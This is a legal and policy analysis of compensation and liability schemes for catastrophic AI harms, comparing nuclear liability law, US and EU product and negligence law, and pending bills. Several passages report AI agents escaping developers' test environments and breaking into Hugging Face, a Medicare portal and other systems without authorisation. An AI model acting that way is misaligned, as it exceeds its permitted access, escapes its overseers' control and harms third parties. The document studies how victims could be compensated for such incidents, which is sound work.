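# Designing compensation and liability channelling for large-scale AI harms

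## The problem a compensation scheme has to solve

When a company harms someone, the law can usually make it pay, but only if the company has enough money. A single accident involving artificial intelligence (AI) might injure or impoverish so many people that the company responsible could not pay them all, even if it sold everything it owned. A compensation scheme is a set of rules, written before any such event, that settles who owes the victims money, how much they owe, where the money comes from and who decides on the claims. Governments have had such schemes for nuclear power since the 1950s. Some scholars now want something similar for AI developers, the companies that train a model and decide on its release.

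### A cyberattack and an epidemic

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model entered several computer networks without authorisation, finally hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), a statement on behalf of 15 states. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that company officials had admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports the company's reply that it is working on the problem and that every major AI lab faces it, which would make the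 hazard industry-wide.

That attack hit a technology firm, but an attack on the systems that settle payments between banks and shops would reach nearly everyone. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* describes such a scenario, which the insurance market Lloyd's modelled in 2023 and rated as roughly a one-in-thirty-year event. The scenario predates today's agents, so its odds are a weak guide to the risk they pose, but the $3.5 trillion figure is useful as an indication of how large the losses could be.

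AI agents have become much better at cyberattacks. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute saw a model complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of a later OpenAI model, found that it succeeded on average in 59% of full attack scenarios, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. G7 finance ministers have approved exercises that simulate AI attacks on banks, as Sellers reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (2026). Victims could not rely on their own insurance to cover the losses. The Bank for International Settlements cites an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, with small and medium-sized firms the worst covered.

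The biological case is still hypothetical. An attacker with some laboratory skill uses a model's help to complete steps they could not have managed alone, then releases a pathogen. The victims are those who fall ill or die and those who lose income while the authorities contain the outbreak. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, warn of catastrophic damage if someone steals an advanced model and uses it to speed up work on biological weapons. Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the AI industry and legislators in several American states also acknowledge catastrophic risks from advanced AI. For a lawyer, the biological case is distinctive because a criminal deliberately causes the harm, whereas there may be no criminal when AI agents attack on their own. The attacker will hardly ever have the money to compensate the victims.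 The developer may have it, but did not intend the harm.

Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI risk, tested whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or pull out. These findings rest on finances from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Trout also chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, so it is a poor forecast of the damage. The whole surplus behind American property and casualty insurance was about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario. Only part of such a loss would become valid legal claims, but even five per cent of it would be $175 billion.

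### Paying for the accident and preventing it

Liability compensates people for their losses. It also gives companies a reason to take care, because a company that could have prevented a loss has to pay for it. A scheme can do one of these very well without doing the other at all.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion accident. A safety measure that costs $400 million a year would halve that chance. On average, the measure would prevent $500 million of harm a year (half a per cent of $100 billion), so it is worth having. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the measure would save it only $50 million a year on average, and it doesn't buy it. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay all the damages it may owe, so the part it can't pay doesn't deter it.

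A state backstop is public money, promised in advance or supplied afterwards, for losses beyond private means. If the government promises to cover whatever the developer cannot pay, every victim is paid in full, but the developer's calculation does not change. It changes only if the developer must buy cover for the other $90 billion at a price that reflects its risk. A fair premium would then be $900 million a year without the safety measure and $450 million with it.

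| Arrangement | Victims receive | Yearly saving to the developer from the measure | Buys it for $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| State pays the rest, free of charge | $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| Developer buys cover for the rest at a price that follows its risk | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The bottom row assumes that an insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one and can provide $90 billion, more than four times Trout's ceiling for commercial cover. Much of the difficulty in designing a real scheme is in meeting those two conditions.

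Real companies also consider more than this arithmetic. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) gave judgment-proof developers as a leading reason for compulsory insurance, but a year later he had changed his mind about that argument. The simple model counts only what a company owns today and leaves out future profits and whatever else its owners care about. In his 2025 article, Trout asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident, and he suspects not. He thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders and other pressures matter at least as much. This is only a thought experiment, but it suggests that even a correctly calculated scheme could change behaviour less than the table implies.

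### Terms from nuclear law

Strict liability is liability for causing harm, without proof of fault. Victims do not have to show what the engineers should have done differently, but they must still show that the accident caused their loss.

Channelling is a legal rule that directs all claims for a kind of accident to one party and shields the others. At a nuclear plant that party is the operator, and victims need not pursue its investors or suppliers, as Vásquez-Maignan explains in *Nuclear Liability in Practice* (2017). Recourse is the right of a party that has paid victims to recover money from others who contributed to the harm. It determines who finally bears the cost without changing whom victims claim from, so a law can combine strict channelling with wide recourse or almost none.

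A liability cap is a legal maximum on what the liable party owes for one event. It is partly a gift to the industry. The case for it is that premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive, and that a company's own wealth limits what it pays anyway. Trout's 2024 paper therefore recommends compulsory insurance and a cap well above what developers could pay themselves. Like deposits or guarantees, this insurance would be a form of financial security, which a company must hold in advance to pay claims.

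### Fukushima and the 1961 Act

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami onto the coast. Nearly 16,000 people died and almost 3,000 went missing. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the cooling failed, fuel in three reactors melted and radiation escaped. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. According to Vásquez-Maignan, the accident caused no direct casualties, but about 160,000 people were evacuated, and 100,000 of them were still away from home in January 2016.

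Japan had a law ready, the Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage of 1961, which appears in translation in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan’s Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). Its main rules are short:

- The operator is strictly liable, except after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" or an insurrection (section 3).
- Nobody else is liable, and ordinary product liability law does not apply (section 4).
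- The operator has recourse only against a third party who caused the damage wilfully, unless a contract gives it more (section 5).
- The operator must hold financial security of up to ¥120 billion, about €1 billion, for each site (section 7).
- If the bill exceeds that security, the government gives the operator the aid it needs, where the government deems this necessary and parliament approves (section 16).

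The Act contains no general cap, which makes Japan one of the few countries with unlimited operator liability. The government read the Act's exception for natural disasters as covering only events beyond all imagination. It pointed to earlier earthquakes and tsunamis comparable in scale to those of March 2011, and treated TEPCO as liable.

By February 2017 TEPCO had paid about ¥7 trillion, nearly sixty times its financial security. Its liability was unlimited, but it could pay this much only because the state financed it. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, victims would have ranked level with its ordinary creditors and behind the holders of its secured bonds, according to the commentary that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published with the Act. Vásquez-Maignan adds that they would have had to wait until the proceedings closed, and could not have claimed for damage they suffered after the proceedings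 began.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Governments concluded in the 1950s that ordinary law could not handle a major reactor accident. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to assure the public of payment and to protect investors and suppliers from ruinous claims. AI raises the same concerns. It is a useful technology with a small chance of an enormous accident, and insurers have almost no claims history from which to price that risk. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and find nuclear energy the most direct parallel because the damage could exceed any industry's ability to compensate. In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes closely following the nuclear model, with strict, exclusive and capped liability for developers after a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused or easily could have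 caused catastrophic losses. Nuclear law is also useful to study because the Fukushima accident tested a channelled liability scheme at full scale.

Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, and that AI has none of these. Kierans and colleagues reply that their analogy is to civilian power stations, not weapons. That does not fully answer the objection, because civilian nuclear law relies on much the same features, as the text of the Japanese Act shows.

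The Act defines an operator as the holder of a permit or licence. Japan had 50 operational reactors after the accident and the world had 435, so it was clear who ran the plant. An AI model, by contrast, may reach the public through thousands of deployers, the companies and people that use it in a product, service or task. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

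Location is also a problem. The Act attaches financial security to a site, and in 2011 officials could draw a circle around the plant and start with the people inside it. An attack by AI agents isn't confined to the area around one site, and its victims may live in dozens of countries.

An AI system's role in causing damage is also harder to prove than radiation's. The Act defines nuclear damage as damage from fission, radiation or the toxicity of nuclear material. Instruments can measure radiation, and the authorities identified individual spots where a year's dose would exceed 20 millisieverts, but no instrument detects a model's contribution to an attack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) foresees disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident".

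Measurement settled fewer of the Fukushima claims than this contrast suggests. An official estimate in October 2011 put "rumour-related" damage, mainly trade lost because customers feared contamination, at ¥1.3 trillion, more than twice the estimate for lost property value. The test for those claims was whether an average person's fear of contamination was reasonable, which a Geiger counter could not measure.

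So nuclear law is a better guide to paying for a disaster than to deciding what counts as one and which company is liable. Once those questions are settled, an AI scheme would face much of what Japan faced: damages far above the financial security, a liable company that the state may be unwilling to let fail, and a very large number of claims.

### The choices in order

We judge each choice by whether victims get paid, whether a government could set up and run the scheme, and how it affects developers' incentives to spend on safety. Each choice narrows the ones after it, which is why we take them in this order.

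1. What can victims already recover under existing law, and where does it leave them short?
2. Which harms count as a covered event, an AI-caused harm that meets the legal definition for entering the scheme?
3. Who is liable: the developer, the deployer or both, and with what recourse?
4. Must victims prove fault, and is there a cap?
5. Who insures the liability, for how much, and does the rest of the industry share the cost?
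6. What does the state add, and what does it charge for it?
7. Who decides the claims, and on what evidence?

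## What victims could recover under existing law

Unless legislatures pass new laws, the victims of an AI disaster will have to sue under the ordinary law of their country. That law may work adequately when a solvent developer causes physical injuries. It works badly for businesses that suffer financial losses, and these businesses would probably be the largest group of claimants after a large cyberattack.

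Suppose AI agents break into the computers of a food wholesaler that has never bought an AI product, and erase its stock and customer records. Restoring the records costs $300,000. Meanwhile the wholesaler can't take orders, loses $4 million of trade and closes. The restaurants it supplied lose another $2 million between them.

### Negligence in the United States

The wholesaler's American lawyer would probably start with negligence, which is mostly state law. The wholesaler must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss.

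Duty is a serious obstacle to recovering purely financial losses, whether or not AI caused them. American courts generally expect people to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, but they recognise no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to businesses that lost trade when a months-long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles suburb. The businesses could not recover in negligence, partly because the judges saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected firms should be paid.

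A business can usually recover lost profits if they follow from damage to its own property. The wholesaler's $4 million may therefore depend on whether erased records count as damaged property, and American courts disagree about that. The restaurants lost only money and would normally get nothing. In a long failure of the payment system, like the one Lloyd's modelled, nearly every victim would also lose only money.

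To prove breach, the wholesaler has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. The developer in the earlier example would fail this test because it refused to buy a safety measure that cost less than the harm the measure would have prevented.

The developer also holds most of the evidence about what precautions were possible. American claimants can demand internal documents, but usually only after a judge has found their complaint plausible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that opaque systems and long supply chains put claimants at a persistent disadvantage in proving their case.

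To prove causation, the wholesaler must identify the model that the agents ran on and show that the attack would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If a criminal directed the agents, the developer will argue that the crime was the legal cause of the loss. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the precaution was needed to guard against that kind of crime. Developers publish test results on how well their models can hack, so they would struggle to argue that such a crime was unforeseeable. If the agents acted on their own, the dispute shifts to whether the developer could have foreseen that kind of behaviour.

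### Product liability, contracts and bankruptcy

Under product liability law, a seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product, in principle without proof of fault. But in many states, a claimant who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which requires much the same evidence as proving negligence.

It is also unclear whether a model is a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property, plus other items that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. A model that customers reach over the internet fits this definition awkwardly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its output. That was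 an early ruling, and other courts need not follow it. Product liability also generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes, so it is a poor fit for agents that escape from a developer's internal tests.

If the wholesaler had been the developer's customer, its position could be even worse. Terms of service commonly cap the provider's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year, and American courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. The contract doesn't bind outsiders, but its cap may still affect an outsider who sues the deployer, because it can stop the deployer from recovering the damages from the developer.

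Suppose the wholesaler wins anyway, along with thousands of others. The developer can then file for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits and, as in Japan, means victims are paid after secured lenders. The Californian utility PG&E did this in 2019 after a series of wildfires. Its victims got a trust nominally worth about $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares, and the trust has paid roughly 70% of the value of approved claims. PG&E had millions of customers who couldn't easily leave, but a developer's value lies largely in its models, staff and expected profits, and a disaster could destroy much of that within weeks.

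### The European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

The new rules give claimants considerable help with evidence:

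- A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption.
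- A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim.
- Terms of service cannot exclude or limit that liability.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

None of this helps the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim under the Directive. A sole trader is a natural person but would recover little more, because the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for those purposes, and purely financial loss does not qualify by itself.

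The answer is different for other victims of the same attack:

| Victim | American negligence law | Revised EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Patient injured when a hospital's systems fail | Can claim, with proof of fault | Can claim, with proof or presumption of a defect |
| Household whose family photographs the agents erase | Uncertain, since data may not count as property | Can claim |
| The wholesaler | Uncertain, for the same reason | Cannot claim |
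| The restaurants it supplied | Usually cannot claim | Cannot claim |

Even the patient could lose a claim in Europe. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market, which would protect a developer whose agents escaped during testing. In most cases it can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Developers would surely try the second defence for behaviour that nobody had seen before.

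Member states must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and a claimant has to check whether their own country has done so. A directive binds governments, not companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on it directly against a developer. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither route to compensation is quick.

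The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have done more for the wholesaler. It was meant to make fault easier to prove under national law, for companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

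The wholesaler must therefore rely on national law alone, which varies by country. French law compensates financial loss caused by fault fairly generously, whereas the main negligence rule in the German civil code covers damage to property but not purely financial loss. Amid renewed calls for liability legislation, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei spoke to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the withdrawal, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing, which is where the revised Product Liability Directive is weakest.

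### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has already led to a lawsuit under existing American law. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were leaving the test environment and misusing other people's resources. It also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

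California's first legal theory against OpenAI rests on the state's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The second theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a whole community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also seeks civil penalties.

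Damages do not appear in the complaint's title, and civil penalties go to public funds. Hugging Face and our wholesaler would each have to bring their own claims for their losses. Under California law, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it specially injured them, which is hard to show when thousands of businesses suffered the same harm.

Public nuisance claims can produce large sums. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million after Californian cities and counties sued them for public nuisance over lead paint in homes. But that money was meant to remove a hazard, and there may be nothing left to remove after a cyberattack has ended.

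OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI also replied that every major lab faces the same problem. That would be a weak defence in a negligence case, because American courts have held since the 1930s that an entire industry can be careless. It would be more useful against a claim of defective design, because if no lab can reliably control its agents, a claimant will struggle to point to a safer alternative.

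The suit could still help private claimants by uncovering evidence. A finding that OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks would give them much of what they need to prove breach, though a settlement without admissions would give them far less. Getting the evidence may take a long time in any case. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The wholesaler would seek the same documents with a much smaller legal budget.

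### The administration's case for existing law

*Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue existing liability law would make AI safer more effectively than new rules. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so.

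This position has some merit. Negligence law is already in force, it needs no definition of AI, and judges can adapt it to technologies that a statute's drafters did not foresee. A developer that fears a very large but uncertain damages award may also take more care than one that only has to follow a list of rules.

Lawyers and policy researchers doubt that existing law is clear about who is liable for harm involving AI. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also finds that existing law may offer no clear answer.

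The federal statute that seems to fit best is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It lets victims of hacking sue the hacker, and it counts revenue lost during a service interruption as a loss, which negligence law tends not to compensate. But its hacking offences generally require intentional access, and it expressly bars civil suits over negligently designed software. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that it is hard to hold anyone responsible for an AI agent's actions under current law, particularly when no human intended the crime, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

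Much of this debate concerns what is new about AI, and courts could resolve some of those questions against the developer within a few years. But the rule against recovering purely financial loss is long established, and it would defeat the restaurants' claims even if a court clearly found the developer at fault. So even on the administration's optimistic reading, existing law would leave many victims of a large cyberattack without compensation.

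### What Congress has before it

None of the federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the proposal aimed most directly at the wholesaler's problem. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced the bill, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also bring cases.

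This would largely remove the problem of intent. The wholesaler could easily show that the developer knew what its model could do, since developers publish the tests. But the wholesaler would still have to prove fault by showing that the safeguards were unreasonable, which would still involve a fight over internal evidence. If the Act's existing definition of loss applied to the new claims, the wholesaler could also seek its $4 million of lost trade. The restaurants would have a weaker case, because nobody hacked them. The bill's prospects are uncertain, since Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

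House Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm that their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. The wholesaler is such a third party, but how much it would gain depends on whether the final text counts lost trade as harm. A law that only clarified who is responsible for physical damage would do little for either the wholesaler or the restaurants.

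The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious liability regime. A developer could no longer defend itself by saying it never meant its agents to attack anyone. The draft would not override stronger state laws, so the wholesaler could keep its negligence claim. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the liability clause were among them and Congress passed the bill in spring 2027, the clause would apply from autumn 2028.

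Two other Senate proposals would change the general law instead of adding a rule for agents. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would settle whether a model is a product. But the claim for unreasonably dangerous defects concerns defects present when the system was deployed, so it is again doubtful whether it would cover agents that escape before release.

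The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Although the Act is named after Trump, it is hard to reconcile with his administration's preference for existing law. Under the Act, developers and deployers could owe the wholesaler the duty of care that state courts are reluctant to recognise, provided that foreseeable harm included financial loss.

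Even with a stronger right to sue, victims can recover only what the defendant can pay. If one of these bills passed and 50,000 businesses like the wholesaler each proved their entire loss of $4.3 million, the developer would owe $215 billion. Before lawyers and secured lenders took their share, a developer worth $10 billion could pay each business $200,000, which is less than the wholesaler spent on restoring its records.

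## Deciding which AI harms the scheme covers

A special compensation scheme needs a trigger, a legal test that separates covered events from ordinary disputes. Japan's 1961 nuclear law has almost no trigger, since it applies to any nuclear damage, however small. It governed claims from both a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura and the Fukushima disaster. Such a wide rule was workable because hardly anything outside licensed nuclear sites causes nuclear damage. AI, by contrast, has more than a billion users. If one in ten thousand of them received $5,000 a year for bad advice from a chatbot, the scheme would pay out $500 million a year even without a disaster.

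If the trigger is too narrow, victims have to go back to the ordinary courts, where the wholesaler would struggle and its restaurants would probably lose. Any fixed threshold also means that a small difference in damage can decide whether the scheme applies. With a threshold of $1 billion, victims of an attack that did $990 million of damage would have to sue under existing law, and lawyers would spend years arguing over whether there was another $10 million of damage.

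### Four definitions compared

Trout's "Critical AI Occurrences" include near misses as well as catastrophes. His 2024 paper suggests they could be defined by a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, threats such as biological or nuclear weapons, or targets such as critical infrastructure. It doesn't choose among these criteria, set any figures or name a body to decide whether an event qualifies.

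The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, defines harm as catastrophic if an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The casualties can come from one event or build up over twelve months across a single developer's models.

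The other two definitions do not set compensation at all. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes safety and reporting duties on developers. It concerns foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

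- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A large developer that breaks the law's main duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek it.

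Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, sets out when the government may block a model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

| | Trout | Future of Life Institute | California SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
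|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governs | Liability | Liability | Safety duties | Blocking a model |
| Casualties | No figure | 100 deaths or 500 injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Money | No figure | Over $1 billion, property | Over $1 billion, property | Over $1 billion, damage |
| Cause | Left open | Any harm an AI model causes | Three listed behaviours | Bioweapon, loss of control or cyberattack |

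A compensation threshold should be set at the point where ordinary law stops working. The last two thresholds were chosen to show when officials should worry, so copying them into a compensation law without further thought would be a mistake. Fifty wrongful-death awards of $10 million each come to $500 million, which a developer worth $10 billion could pay without any scheme. But if 20,000 small businesses each lost $40,000, the total would be only $800 million, and few of them could afford to sue.

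A threshold can even work against victims. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), the protection would apply if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Future of Life Institute's model bill instead adds a new claim to existing ones, so victims whose harm falls below its threshold keep the claims they already had.

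### Three cases

The definitions give different answers in fairly ordinary examples:

1. Agents escape from a developer's internal test and, over six weeks, erase the records of 3,000 food wholesalers. Each wholesaler spends $300,000 on restoring them and loses $4 million of trade, as in the earlier example. That makes $900 million of restoration costs and $12 billion of lost trade. Nobody is hurt.
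2. A criminal uses a model's expert help to make and release a pathogen. Twenty people die and 45 become seriously ill before health authorities contain the outbreak.
3. A general-purpose model, built into hospital software, repeats the same dosing error for ten months. It kills 130 patients in 90 hospitals.

| | Trout | Future of Life Institute | California SB 53 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
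| Escaped agents | Probably | Only as a disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | Yes, if lost trade is damage |
| Pathogen | Probably | No, unless it disrupts infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Dosing error | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

For SB 53 and Anthropic's draft, "yes" means only that the harm is the right size and kind. The escaped agents miss SB 53's threshold because restoring the records costs less than $1 billion and lost trade probably isn't damage to property. The pathogen causes too few casualties for the Future of Life Institute's bill. The dosing error involves no single incident and none of SB 53's three behaviours. Trout's definition might cover all three cases, but mainly because he left the numbers blank.

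### Who decides, and when

A threshold based on deaths is fairly quick to check, but it would exclude most cyberattacks. A threshold based on financial losses would include them, but the total may take months to establish, and the first victims need to know sooner whether the scheme covers them.

American nuclear law solves this with an official decision based on estimates. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The companies involved then cannot use several defences, including that they were not at fault. To declare one, the Commission must find that substantial radiation left the site and that the damage is substantial. Damage of $5 million is enough, and the Commission may count damage that will probably occur later.

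Officials may still decide against the victims, or never decide. More than 100,000 people fled the area around the Three Mile Island plant after its 1979 accident, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the accident did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped. Insurers had already paid evacuees' expenses, since their policies did not depend on the ruling. The federal terrorism insurance programme covers only attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies, and the Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. An AI scheme would do better to have an independent body decide by a fixed deadline, and to allow appeals to a court.

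Near misses make it harder to decide which harms to cover. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several intrusions besides the one at Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic disclosed four cases of unauthorised access. Trout's definition would cover any of these that "easily could have" been catastrophic. A separate LawAI commentary likewise argues that labs should face consequences for limited harms that suggest catastrophe was reasonably likely.

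Including near misses is good for safety, because developers would pay for warning signs and insurers would gain some claims history. It would also cost little, since the scheme would pay only for losses that occurred. But a judge would have to guess what the agents might have done next. A judge could more easily apply a list of observable facts, such as whether agents outside their developer's control had gained the power to change a hospital's or bank's records.

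### Small harms that add up

SB 53 requires a single incident. An earlier version of the bill covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The earlier wording would have fitted the escaped agents better, because under the single-incident requirement a defendant could argue that 3,000 break-ins over six weeks were all separate incidents.

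The Future of Life Institute's twelve-month total avoids that argument but depends partly on how many users a developer has. Suppose two developers' models each cause one death a year per million users. The developer with 100 million users reaches 100 deaths and the one with 10 million reaches only 10, though their models are equally dangerous. The total could also combine an unrelated suicide, dosing error and factory accident.

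It would be better to group harms by their common cause, such as the same fault in the same model or the same group of agents. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, similarly treat all the damage from a storm within 72 hours as one event, though an AI scheme would need a much longer window. The dosing error would then qualify, while a hundred unrelated complaints would stay in the ordinary courts. But somebody has to discover the common cause, and bereaved families may not hear of it for years. The model bill allows for this delay by starting its six-year time limit only when the victim discovers the injury or reasonably should have.

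Some slow harms do not belong in such a scheme. If AI gradually lowers wages in an occupation, there is no event to declare and no way to tell how much each model reduced each worker's pay. Taxes and welfare payments are better suited to that problem.

### Criminals and agents acting alone

SB 53 covers cases where a model gives a criminal expert help with a biological weapon. But its cyberattack clause applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal closely directs the agents. That limit may make sense in a law about developers' safety duties. In a compensation scheme, it would make a wholesaler's compensation depend on whether someone was directing the agents, which investigators might never find out.

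The Future of Life Institute's bill has no such condition, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. But the bill doesn't expressly settle whether a criminal's intervention breaks the chain of causation. A scheme should settle this in the victims' favour. Under Japan's nuclear law, for example, the operator generally remains liable to victims even when a saboteur causes the accident.

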